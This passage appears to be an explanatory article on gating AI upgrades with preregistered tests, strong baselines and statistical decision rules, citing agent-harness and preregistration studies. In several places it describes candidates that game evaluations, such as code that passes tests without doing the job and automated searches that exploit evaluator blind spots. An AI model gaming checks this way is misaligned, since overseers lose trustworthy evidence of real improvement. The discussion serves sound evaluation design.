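# Evaluation gates for AI upgrades: registered tests, baseline comparisons and how candidates game them

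## What it means to gate an upgrade on an evaluation

An evaluation gate is a rule that lets a changed AI system replace the current one only if the changed system passes tests fixed in advance and beats a stated baseline. Software teams have long used similar checkpoints, called quality gates, to check programmers' changes before they reach users. Such checks are harder to apply to AI systems for two reasons. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single pass or fail is less informative than it is for ordinary code. A change can also raise a system's average performance while breaking things that worked before.

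The *candidate* is the changed system, and the *incumbent* is the version it would replace. *Promotion* is the decision to make the candidate the new incumbent. A *proposer* (a person, a team or another program) produces candidates, and an *evaluator* (test code, a model acting as judge, or people) scores them. The *baseline* is the system the candidate has to beat, usually the incumbent.

### What counts as an upgrade

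New weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model, are the most visible kind of upgrade but probably not the most frequent. Many AI products are agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes, acts through tools and repeats until some stopping condition. It calls everything around the model the *harness*: prompts, tool definitions, memory, stored skills and the code that orders the steps. Editing any of these can change what the agent does without changing the weights.

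The most detailed recent case is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic spent weeks investigating complaints that its coding agent had got worse and traced them to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it changed how the agent stores its earlier reasoning, and a bug made the agent discard that reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer.

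The length limit was a sensible response to the newest model's wordiness, and several weeks of internal testing showed no regression in the evaluations the team ran. After the complaints, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the length limit on April 20. All of an agent's behaviours depend on the same weights and prompt, so an edit aimed at one behaviour can affect others, including some that nobody thought to test.

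New weights have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines *negative flips*, tasks that the old model gets right and its successor gets wrong. The study compared five pairs of successive small open-weight models, whose average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points from one version to the next. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Each model gave only one answer per problem, so some of the flips may reflect problems that both versions could solve only some of the time, rather than lost skills.

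Deleting an instruction also counts as a change to test. An Anthropic guide to testing coding agents describes an engineer who shortens the agent's instruction file and drops a seemingly redundant line about not logging response bodies. Other safeguards already keep fields marked as personal data out of the logs, but they miss an unmarked free-text field, which in the test case holds a customer's name and phone number. The guide recommends running a suite of 20 to 50 real tasks whenever the configuration changes. In this example, one check fails and the line goes back in before the change merges.

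The notes an agent saves to memory are upgrades, because they change what it does later, but they often aren't gated. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) compares five earlier systems, including Reflexion and ExpeL, in which agents write lasting notes or rules for themselves. None of the five requires a measured test showing that older behaviour still works before a note is kept.

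### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a team tests its coding agent on 200 programming tasks. The incumbent version solves 120. Someone rewrites part of the harness, and the candidate version solves 130.

| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent solves | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Incumbent fails | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The gain is ten tasks, or five percentage points. The candidate did better than the baseline on 18 tasks, worse on 8, and the same on the other 174. The team has to decide whether 18 against 8 reflects a real difference, and whether any of the 8 losses is unacceptable.

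### One gate from proposal to decision

A gate works better if the proposer first states what the change is for. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that every harness edit come with a "change contract" that names the component the edit modifies, the failure it addresses, the predicted improvement, the behaviour it must preserve, the evaluation that could disprove the prediction, and the way to undo the edit.

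*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the later steps in detail for one working gate. The gate tests a marketing assistant, made of eight cooperating agents, that its developers were still testing internally. Every merge of new code into the main branch starts a pipeline that builds the candidate in an isolated staging environment and asks it a bank of test questions. The pipeline records each answer along with its route, sources and timing, and computes five measures.

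| Measure | What it counts | Needed to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed without a logged issue | At least 80% |
| Context preservation | Multi-turn research tests in which the agent keeps the context | At least 90% |
| Latency | Time within which 95% of responses arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety | Safety tests, such as attempts to override instructions, that the agent passes | At least 95% |
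| Evidence coverage | Answers that needed outside sources and cite them | At least 80% |

If all five measures meet their thresholds, the decision is PROMOTE. If any falls below a critical line, set at 70% of its threshold (56% for evidence coverage, for instance), the decision is ROLLBACK. Otherwise the decision is HOLD, and engineers examine the build by hand. The name ROLLBACK is slightly misleading, because the build has not replaced anything yet and the decision is a firm rejection. A rollback usually undoes a promotion that has already happened, as when Anthropic withdrew its length limit.

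Over four weeks Maiorano logged 38 runs, of which 36 ended in PROMOTE, 2 in ROLLBACK and none in HOLD. Both rejected builds had a task success rate of 100%. They failed because only half of the answers that needed sources had any, and a gate that didn't check for sources would have promoted both. This is a good argument for *guardrail metrics*, measures that must not get worse even when the main score rises.

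The study is weaker evidence that the gate catches failures in general. Both rejections came in the first two runs. The only severe failures in the study are builds that the gate rejected, so the finding that it missed none is partly circular. Two people and a judging model also reviewed 60 test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judging model rejected 9 of the 40 cases that had passed, for faults such as truncated answers and invented product features. One of the two people agreed with the gate no more often than chance would predict. Some disagreement was to be expected, because 16 of the 20 failed cases had failed for slowness, which a reader of the text can't see.

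The thresholds are also fixed numbers, and the rule never compares a build with the one before it. Run 26 had a success rate of 97.2% on 106 tests. Run 27 passed six fewer tests on a suite of the same size, a rate of 91.5%, and the gate promoted it. The drop may well have been noise, but the rule gave the team no reason to investigate it. Fixed thresholds can also miss an improvement. In the 200-task example, an agent at 60% and its replacement at 65% would both land in HOLD on task success, since both lie between 56% and 80%, even if the replacement is clearly better. A fixed floor guarantees a minimum score on the tests, but a team needs to compare versions to claim that the new one is better.

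### Two ways to be wrong

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formalizes that comparison. Write *A* for the current agent, *c* for a change to its harness and *A* ⊕ *c* for the agent with the change. Let *J*(*A*) be *A*'s expected reward over the tasks its users bring. Reliable adoption requires *J*(*A* ⊕ *c*) > *J*(*A*). Nobody can observe *J* directly, because users keep bringing new tasks, so the gate uses scores on a finite validation set.

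The scores differ from what the team cares about in two ways. The 200 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that users bring, and the score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *target*, the quality that the people running the system want. A program can pass every test in a suite even though no maintainer would accept it. In Chen and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

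A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false promotion* installs a candidate that is no better than the incumbent on the target population of tasks, and a *false rejection* turns away a candidate that is better. For a test set of a given size, a stricter rule reduces false promotions but increases false rejections. A false promotion has more lasting effects, because that candidate serves users and becomes the standard for the next one. After a false rejection, the team still has its current system and can usually test the idea again with more tasks.

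The evidence required depends on the purpose of the change. A *superiority* rule requires evidence that the candidate is better, which suits a rewrite meant to solve more tasks. A *non-inferiority* rule requires evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than a stated margin, which suits a change meant to reduce cost or increase speed. With a margin of two percentage points, the team in the example would accept a cheaper agent whose true success rate was 58% instead of 60%. But the data would have to rule out a true rate below 58%, and an observed score of 116 out of 200 (58%) is not enough to do so.

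Anthropic made a non-inferiority judgment in March when it chose a lower effort setting. Its internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster, and the company considered the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. The tests seem to have got the direction of the change right, but the company misjudged how large a loss its users would accept.

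Some gates combine the two kinds of rule. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a harness edit must raise accuracy by at least a set amount on the current batch of tasks and must not lower it by more than a set tolerance on any of several recent batches. *Self-Harness* (2026) has a model propose edits to its own harness and promotes only those that pass a non-regression rule. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that higher-stakes changes would need more than a pass rate that does not fall. A pass rate can stay the same even when an edit causes some tasks to fail, if it causes an equal number of others to pass.

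### Danger thresholds, leaderboards and alarms

AI developers also test models to find out whether they are too dangerous to release, which is a separate question from whether they are better than the last version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level must have them during development as well. (That is the version of April 2025; Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.)

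A higher capability score helps a candidate pass a promotion gate, but it can also put the candidate over a danger threshold and count against its release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Its predecessor had been rated only High. The added capability that raised the rating presumably also made the new model more useful to security researchers.

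The baselines differ too. A promotion gate usually compares the candidate with the incumbent, so its baseline changes with every promotion. The High threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework concerns how much a model helps a novice relative to a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If that baseline moved with each release, a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous capability without any one of them looking large.

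A leaderboard ranks systems on a shared test, but a new entry doesn't change any product, and the top system may be worse than the incumbent on a given team's tasks. Maiorano similarly distinguishes offline benchmarking from a check inside the release pipeline. A monitoring alarm does lead to action, but only after promotion, when users have already encountered the fault. In the case Anthropic described, user reports served as the alarm. The company at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback, and the bug that discarded the agent's reasoning lasted about two weeks.

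### The argument for gating

Trusting a gate means inferring that a candidate that passed is better than the current system. Four conditions together support this inference.

1. The team fixed the criterion (tasks, measures, baseline and decision rule) before anyone saw the candidate's results.
2. The baseline is strong: the incumbent running at its best, and any simple alternative that would do the same job.
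3. The difference is larger than noise would produce, including the noise that comes from using the same tasks again and again.
4. The evaluator tracks the target on the candidates that proposers actually submit, and not only on the examples its designers checked.

A gate can meet three of these conditions and still mislead. In the earlier example, the candidate passed 130 of the 200 tasks and the incumbent passed 120. If the team chose the tasks after seeing where the candidate did well, the ten-task lead reflects that choice. If the incumbent ran with a shorter time limit, the candidate may have scored higher only because it had more time. If luck often produces a split like 18 against 8, there may be no improvement. And if the candidate writes code that satisfies the tests without doing the job, its score rises but users gain nothing. Each condition also holds only to some degree, so a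 pass can be stronger or weaker evidence of improvement, but it is never proof.

All four are harder to meet when the proposer is a program that submits hundreds of candidates. In the loop that *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* describes, the agent generates changes from its own observed failures, and each promoted version generates the next round. If those failures come from the test tasks, earlier results shape later candidates even though the team fixed the rule beforehand. The baseline changes with every promotion, so one lucky result can make a poor version the standard. Lucky results also become more common as candidates accumulate. A candidate with no real advantage that differs from the incumbent on 26 tasks will win 18 or more of them about 4% of the time, so a hundred such candidates would produce about four apparent improvements of that size. If the evaluator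 has blind spots, a wide search is likely to find them, because the variants that exploit them score well.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language models on school mathematics problems while a separate model proposed edits to their prompts. The loop kept every edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. Of the edits it kept, 30% to 42%, depending on the model, brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The models were tiny by current standards, only the prompts could change, and 120 problems is a modest sample. But the problems had exact answers, which left little room for grading errors, so the false promotions came mostly from noise and from reusing the 40 problems.

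## Registering an evaluation before the results are known

To claim that a pass means improvement, a team has to show that it didn't choose the test to suit the candidate. It can do this by registering the evaluation, which means writing down the tasks, measures, baseline and decision rule, with a date that others can check, before anyone sees the candidate's results on those tasks. The team can still look at other results afterwards, but only the registered comparison can count as a pass.

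### What a record fixes

The practice comes from clinical trials and psychology, where researchers call it preregistration. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapted a standard preregistration form to language models, and much of their template also applies to a gate. They ask for the full prompts and sampling settings, a definition of a valid answer, a rule for invalid ones, and selection criteria precise enough for a third party to apply. A short record for the coding agent with 200 tasks might look like this:

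| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | The harness rewrite, identified by its commit |
| Baseline | The incumbent, run again in the same week with the same model, tools and time limit |
| Tasks | Version 3 of the task set, all 200 tasks |
| Measure | Tasks solved, meaning that every test for the task passes |
| Evaluator | Version 3.2 of the test code; no model acts as judge |
| Runs | One per task for each version |
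| Exclusions | After a crash of the test machine, one rerun with the same settings; after a second crash, drop the task for both versions. A timeout counts as a failure |
| Decision rule | Promote if an equally good candidate would win this many of the differing tasks less than 5% of the time, and if the candidate loses none of the 15 tasks that involve deleting data |
| Amendments | Only the evaluation lead, who builds no candidates, may change the record, in a dated note with a reason. Changes after the first run apply to the next candidate |

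The need for some of these entries becomes clear only when something goes wrong. If the evaluator changes between the incumbent's run and the candidate's, that change alone can produce a difference in scores. If the team hasn't fixed the number of runs in advance, it can repeat a disappointing one. Even an honest team can easily get exclusions wrong. If it decides after the fact which crashes were the machine's fault, it will probably look hardest at the crashes that lowered its candidate's score.

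The decision rule is a formula because nobody knows in advance how many tasks the two versions will differ on. With 26 differing tasks, it requires 18 wins, which an equally good candidate would reach 3.8% of the time. The candidate in the example therefore just passes, as long as none of its 8 losses is among the 15 protected tasks. But many statistical tests count a gap of that size in either direction, which raises the chance to 7.6%, and the same candidate fails. Both versions of the rule are respectable, so the team has to pick one before it knows which would give the result it wants.

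Holding tasks out is a different safeguard from registering a test. It hides the tasks from whoever builds the candidate, so nobody can tune the candidate to them, but a team with 200 secret tasks and no written rule can still choose its measure after seeing the scores. A team can also register a test on public tasks. Li (2026) did so in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, using a set whose answers had been public for years, and acknowledges that the models may have seen the answers in training.

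Version control is closer to registration, but it only records changes. If someone relaxes the 5% threshold to 10% the day after the results, the history will show the edit to anyone who checks, but the candidate will still pass. Registration adds a commitment that later edits don't apply to this candidate. Some companies also keep an *agent registry*, a catalogue of the agents they run or have approved. It has little to do with registration in this sense, because an entry can show that a team approved a version without showing that it committed to the test beforehand.

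### How a tie becomes a pass

Suppose another candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. Their results differ on 26 tasks, of which the candidate wins 13 and loses 13. The team rejects it under the record above.

Without a record, the team might look at the results by type of task. The 200 tasks fall into five types, and the candidate and baseline differed on five or six tasks in each. The candidate won all five of these tasks in bug fixing, but won 8 and lost 13 across the other four types. A candidate no better than the baseline would have a 1 in 32 chance (3.1%) of winning all five, so the bug-fix result on its own passes the 5% threshold. The team might then conclude that the rewrite improves bug fixing, which users complain about most, and promote it.

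The calculation for bug fixing is correct, but it leaves out the other results the team would have been just as happy to report. The table gives the chance that an equal candidate passes when the team has various choices.

| What the team may choose after seeing results | Chance that an equal candidate passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one test on all 26 differing tasks | 3.8% |
| Whether to stop halfway, after 13 differing tasks | 6.8% |
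| All tasks together, or any one of the five types | 14.8% |
| The same, or any of three further measures | 26.9% |

In the second row, the team stops and declares success if the candidate has won at least 10 of the first 13 differing tasks, and otherwise finishes the run. The last row adds running time, token use and a reviewer's rating, and assumes that each gives an equal candidate an independent 5% chance of passing. Real measures overlap, which would lower the figure in that row, but a real team usually has more than nine comparisons to choose from, which would raise it.

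Honest people could take every step in this story, since each step has a reason that would have been good if somebody had written it down earlier. Researchers call it *p-hacking* when someone keeps changing an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Thomas and colleagues cite the example of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which became famous for findings such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators later found that its researchers had often sliced and reanalysed data until an effect appeared, and journals retracted eighteen of the lab's papers.

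### Evidence from medicine and psychology

If free choice produces false successes, successes should become rarer when researchers have to commit in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, from 1970 to 2012. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry where researchers declare a trial's main outcome in advance, opened in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

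This is a before-and-after comparison, and trials weren't randomly assigned to register, so other changes could also explain the result. Patients in later trials probably had better standard care, which left a new drug less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether each trial compared the treatment with a placebo and whether a company co-sponsored it, so they could check whether either difference explained the result.

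The gap in psychology is about as large. A *registered report* is an article that a journal reviews and accepts based on its plan, before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports available in November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

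Again, the format was not assigned at random. Psychologists may choose it to test hypotheses they already doubt or to repeat a contested finding. The format also changes two things at once, because it fixes the plan and guarantees publication whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

A team can't work out from these studies how many false promotions registration would prevent. The studies do give it reason to expect fewer passes after it starts registering evaluations, so a lower pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that the gate has become too strict.

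### Registering a test that takes minutes

An evaluation of a language model may take minutes, so a team can quietly run ten versions of a test, find the one its candidate passes, and then register that one as if it had not been run. Nobody could do this with a large heart trial, which takes years.

When a language model labels research data, a researcher can adjust the prompt until the labels support the desired finding. Thomas and colleagues address this by running the decisive analysis on a model that no company has released yet. The researcher registers the prompt, the settings and a rule for picking the next eligible model, then waits for that model to be released. For someone who registered on a random day during the study period, the median wait would have been about ten days.

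They tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written (presumably none, given the date). The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days in a food diary (about half the time). They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 14 models, registered the plan on March 25, 2026, and then tested six eligible models that appeared later. They counted a false finding whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day as the lower-calorie one at least 53% of the time.

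When the next model ran the same prompt and settings, 17 of 23 false findings about the reviews disappeared, as did 32 of 44 about the diaries. The first eligible model after the registration did not repeat 6 of the previous model's 7 false findings.

In the diary test, false findings seem to have disappeared on the next model mostly because they were lucky results that didn't repeat. With only 100 pairs of days, a model can reach the 53% bar by luck, and 44 of the 184 usable combinations reached it. If reaching the bar on one model had nothing to do with reaching it on the next, about 76% of the false findings would have disappeared, and 73% did. A gate has to deal with lucky results too, but the diary test provides little evidence about prompts that mislead every model in the same way. False findings about the reviews were rarer and recurred somewhat more often than luck would predict,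 though the numbers were small.

Using a newer model without committing to a prompt would not have ruled out false findings. Four of the six later models still gave one with at least one combination, and a researcher free to search could have found it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that, even under the protocol, a researcher could privately register many plans and report only the one that worked. Public registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or by publishing every plan after a delay. Inside a company, the simplest equivalent is probably to number the records and keep all of them, including those for failed candidates.

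A promotion gate has to evaluate the current candidate, so the team can't wait for a future model. The closest alternative is to register the evaluation before the proposer builds the candidate, or at least before the candidate runs on any registered task.

### Locks, dates and amendments

A date in a file proves little if the people who benefit can edit the file. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests models on worlds with invented or outdated physical laws. Zhang locked the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts for each world before generating any data. The lock relies on a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. Zhang put the hash in the file's header and tagged that version in the project's git history. An automatic check recomputes the hash at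 every commit and blocks the commit if the result doesn't match the header. If a criterion turns out to be flawed, Zhang issues a new version with its own tag, leaves the old one in place, and flags the deviation in any results from the new version.

This makes it hard to edit the file unnoticed. It doesn't prove that nobody ran the test before locking it, and someone who controls the whole repository could in principle rewrite the file, the hash and the history together. A timestamp from an outside registry protects against that rewriting, but not against running the test secretly beforehand.

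Li used such a registry, the Open Science Framework, to register four pass criteria for his small open model at 00:36 UTC on October 1, 2026. The model reads a report of a clinical trial and classifies the effect on an outcome as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. The criteria limited how far the model's stated confidence could differ from its accuracy, and required the model to do better than a simple baseline and at least as well as a much larger model. A first version, trained on every available article, met all four criteria.

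Li then wanted to release a second version, trained only on articles with permissive licences. At 15:31 the same day, before the second version had made any test predictions, he filed an amendment. It kept the four criteria and disclosed two facts that weaken the second test: the 1,218 test questions had already been used once, and three decisions about the new model drew on the first model's test results. The second version also met all four criteria. The paper lists each departure from the plan and its effect. For example, a software error prevented one component from being trained, so a planned comparison is missing.

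A test amended in this way is weaker evidence than a fresh test, but readers know how much to discount the result. The same disclosure would help a team that finds a broken task halfway through an evaluation. The team can drop the task for both versions, say whether it had already seen the scores, and report the result with and without the change.

The published case closest to a promotion gate is in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026). Wu had built a program that checks an AI agent's output for fluent but false content. It was running in *shadow mode*, in which its verdicts had no effect, and Wu had to decide whether to promote it to a mode in which its verdicts would lower quality scores and alert a person. Because he had built the program, he didn't trust his own judgment of when it was ready.

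Before reading the shadow data, Wu registered three conditions. The program must have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, must have made at least one confirmed catch or stayed quiet throughout, and must cost almost nothing on quiet days. On July 24, 2026, near the end of a 26-day window with no alarms, he judged that the program met all three. Before switching modes, he also checked the switch and found that the program never read the setting that was supposed to turn the new mode on, so the promotion would have changed nothing.

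The program then went another 12 observed days without an alarm. Wu's registered rules required him to report precision as undefined, because there were no alarms to judge as right or wrong. Without those rules, he could have reported perfect precision because there were no false alarms. The rules also required him to exclude the first day of the new mode, whose log entry lacked a required field.

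He writes in the abstract that he froze the analysis rules before the new mode's trial period opened on July 26. A later section gives the date as July 31, after the trial had begun but before he had read the data. The discrepancy probably made no difference to an alarm count of zero, but an outside timestamp would have shown when he froze the rules.

### Tests written before the feature

Programmers similarly often write the tests for a feature before the feature itself. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) makes this a rule for software that runs AI agents and can propose changes to its own policies. No capability ships until it passes an automatic acceptance suite that existed before the capability did, and the whole accumulated suite runs again on every change.

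Registering the evaluation first matters more when a program proposes the changes. Soni's improver did not choose its target and cannot move it, because the changes it can express cover only policy rules, not the code that judges them. By design, the system may make its own policy stricter without asking, but only a human can approve a looser one. The improver must also predict the effect of each change, and a wrong prediction closes the proposal.

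Soni followed the software through six more releases, during which the suite grew from 122 tests to 563 and the original safety properties kept passing their tests. In one run on real hardware, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70% under the gate, which rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

All of this is one author's account of his own system, and Soni acknowledges that every number comes from his own suite. Writing the test first prevents someone from looking at what the finished feature does and writing a test to match, but it doesn't stop anyone from writing an easy test.

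### Approving changes to medical software in advance

Li, Wu, Zhang and Soni each wrote the rules for their own tests. For medical software in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the rules. A manufacturer that updates an AI-enabled device may need to submit a new marketing application. With a *predetermined change control plan*, it can ask the FDA to authorise a set of future changes when it seeks authorisation for the device.

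According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan should describe the planned modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it covers without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission.

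Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. It might plan to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, and state in advance which test scans it will use, what accuracy the new version must reach and what happens if it falls short. The company could then release a retrained version that met those terms, but could not use the plan to start selling the software as a brain tumour detector.

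The FDA published a draft of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in April 2023. A version marked as nonbinding recommendations followed in December 2024. The current edition is a final version that the National Law Review dates to August 18, 2025.

The plan resembles the record for the coding agent, except that it covers a series of future candidates and someone outside the company has to accept the criteria first. An outside reviewer can reject a measure that is too easy, which a timestamp can't do. A plan for many updates also needs protection against slow decline, where each version is acceptable compared with the last but the losses add up.

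### New failures and bad measures

A record fixed in advance can't include a test for a failure that nobody has thought of. For example, registering the tests that Anthropic's length limit passed would not have revealed the drop that a broader set of evaluations later showed.

Registering an evaluation needn't stop a team from running other tests. Under a sensible record, unregistered evidence can hold back a candidate but can't promote one. The team then writes any newly discovered failure into the next version of the record. Wu's protocol has a similar rule. If a person finds a false output before the program does, the program gets a miss on its record, and the case is used in its further development.

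Under the one-way rule, a team that searches long enough for a reason to reject will find one even in a good candidate, for the same reason that the equal candidate above eventually won something. It probably helps to require that a blocking failure be serious and recur on a rerun, and that a named person explain the decision in writing.

The other objection is that a team can register a bad measure, and I don't think there is a complete answer to it. Wu's second condition could be met by staying silent, so the program was promoted without catching anything during the trial. In offline tests, its fixed rules had missed all four examples of fabrication that they weren't designed for. Zhang locked his criteria carefully and still found that model judges that were reliable in one physics world weren't reliable in another.

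Registration does let people criticise a criterion before anyone uses it to make a decision. Wu's readers can see that his promotion rested on a quiet month, because the registered condition explicitly allowed for one. Before locking a criterion, a team can also test it on old versions whose quality it knows or on deliberately broken ones.

A team may defend a poor measure because it went to the trouble of registering it. If the team discovers the flaw after the candidate has run, it should set the result aside, register a better measure and test again on tasks the candidate hasn't seen.

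## Choosing what the candidate must beat

A carefully registered baseline can still be easy to beat. If it is an incumbent that nobody has tuned, a candidate can pass without being much of an improvement.

Three baselines are useful, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent | Is this a step up from what users have now? | A slow decline over many upgrades, or a gain that comes only from spending more |
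| The best simple alternative on the same budget | Was the change needed? | A loss compared with an incumbent that was already better |
| A fixed older version | Have we gained over time? | A drop from a good version that came later |

In the 200-task example, the candidate solves ten more tasks than the incumbent. Suppose the candidate is a rewritten harness that makes the agent check its work and try again, which takes about twice as much compute. With the same amount of compute, the team could run the incumbent twice on each task and keep the better attempt. If the second attempt solved one in eight of the 80 tasks the incumbent had failed, and the team could tell which attempt had worked, the incumbent would also reach 130. The team could then get the same improvement from a few lines of code that run the agent again, without having to maintain a rewritten harness.

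Now suppose the team reruns last year's version and it solves 128 of the 200 tasks. The candidate still beats the incumbent, but most of its ten-task gain only makes up for a drop in performance since last year.

Both the old version and the old tasks have to remain runnable. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents as their harness gains tools, skills or other agents in stages, while the original tasks and grading stay the same. It reports "harness-induced forgetting". A team that tested each upgrade only on tasks for the newest tools would probably miss this forgetting.

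### Equal terms

A baseline is strong if it gets the same model version, tools, time limit, number of attempts and computing as the candidate, and a similar amount of tuning. Tuning is probably the easiest of these to neglect. A developer may try forty prompts for the candidate but keep a baseline prompt that somebody wrote in an afternoon. Trying forty prompts for the baseline too is tedious, but otherwise the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

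*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) defines a *budget-matched comparator* as a baseline that shows how much improvement the same amount of computing would produce without a self-improvement loop. One example is sampling several answers and keeping the best. The paper also cites Dodge and colleagues, who found that the conclusions of some published model comparisons would change with more or less computing.

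The wording of the test can also favour the candidate. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trains a small model on tasks that the model proposes itself. Its early experiments scored three generations of the model on questions in the training loop's own format. Most of the gain disappeared when the same generations answered a neutrally worded request, because the model had mainly adapted to the format. The later experiments used a separate exam with neutral wording for every generation. The main result, a rough doubling of accuracy, also comes from a fresh exam, so it is more convincing than the early gains.

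### Harness evolution against simple retries

In automatic *harness evolution*, a model reads an agent's failures, edits the harness, tests the new version and repeats. This search runs the agent many times on each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) that earlier studies never compared the method with the obvious alternative of running the agent on the tasks the same number of times without changing the harness.

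They made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Every method started from the same minimal harness, whose only tool ran shell commands, and was allowed five attempts or rounds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without test code, the agent had to choose one final answer by its own judgment. With test code, it could see whether each attempt passed, and a task counted as solved if any of the five did.

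| Method | Without test code | With test code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Starting harness, five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Starting harness, five attempts that each revise the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Five independent attempts with the old harness beat harness evolution in both settings. Without test code, evolution scored slightly below a single attempt with the harness it started from. Making five attempts added 14 points when test code chose among them but only 4 when the model chose, so the gain depends heavily on recognising a good answer.

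When test code was available during the search, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, 2.1 points more than the starting harness. But the starting harness's score with GPT-5.4 mini differed by 2.5 points between the two experiments (59.4% and 56.9%), apparently under the same conditions. A team that compared a new candidate with a stored score could mistake a difference of that size for an upgrade, so under the record for the 200-task example, the team runs the incumbent again.

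The equal-budget comparison isn't entirely fair to harness evolution. Retries use five attempts on every future task, while a better harness, once found, uses one. A search that loses over 89 tasks could therefore be the better use of the budget over ten thousand. That depends on how the evolved harness performs on new tasks, which Wang and colleagues also tested. They evolved the harness on 45 tasks, used another 10 to pick the best version, and ran it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

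With only 34 tasks, each task is worth about three points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. The search was also short, and Wang and colleagues had, with good reason, switched off a component that fetches harnesses already tuned for the benchmark. The result therefore applies to the remaining search, not to the full published method. They suggest that Terminal-Bench may not be very sensitive to the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

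The results on games were very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an agent has to work out the rules as it plays, and it scores agents on how efficiently they act compared with people. The agent revised its harness separately for each game, within a limit of 2,000 actions. It scored higher this way than with a fixed harness, even when the budgets were equal. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 with the fixed harness to 77.5. On a second set of five games, with 12 hours per game, the same model's score rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7.

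The puzzle results also show how much a gain depends on the baseline. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 when it could revise its whole harness. That is 33.6 points higher than with OpenAI's standard Codex harness, 17.1 higher than with a specialised harness held fixed, and 12.3 higher than with the specialised harness as its designers built it, which included a memory the agent could update. A team deciding whether to let the agent edit its tools and skills as well as its memory would need the last comparison.

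### Gains without training

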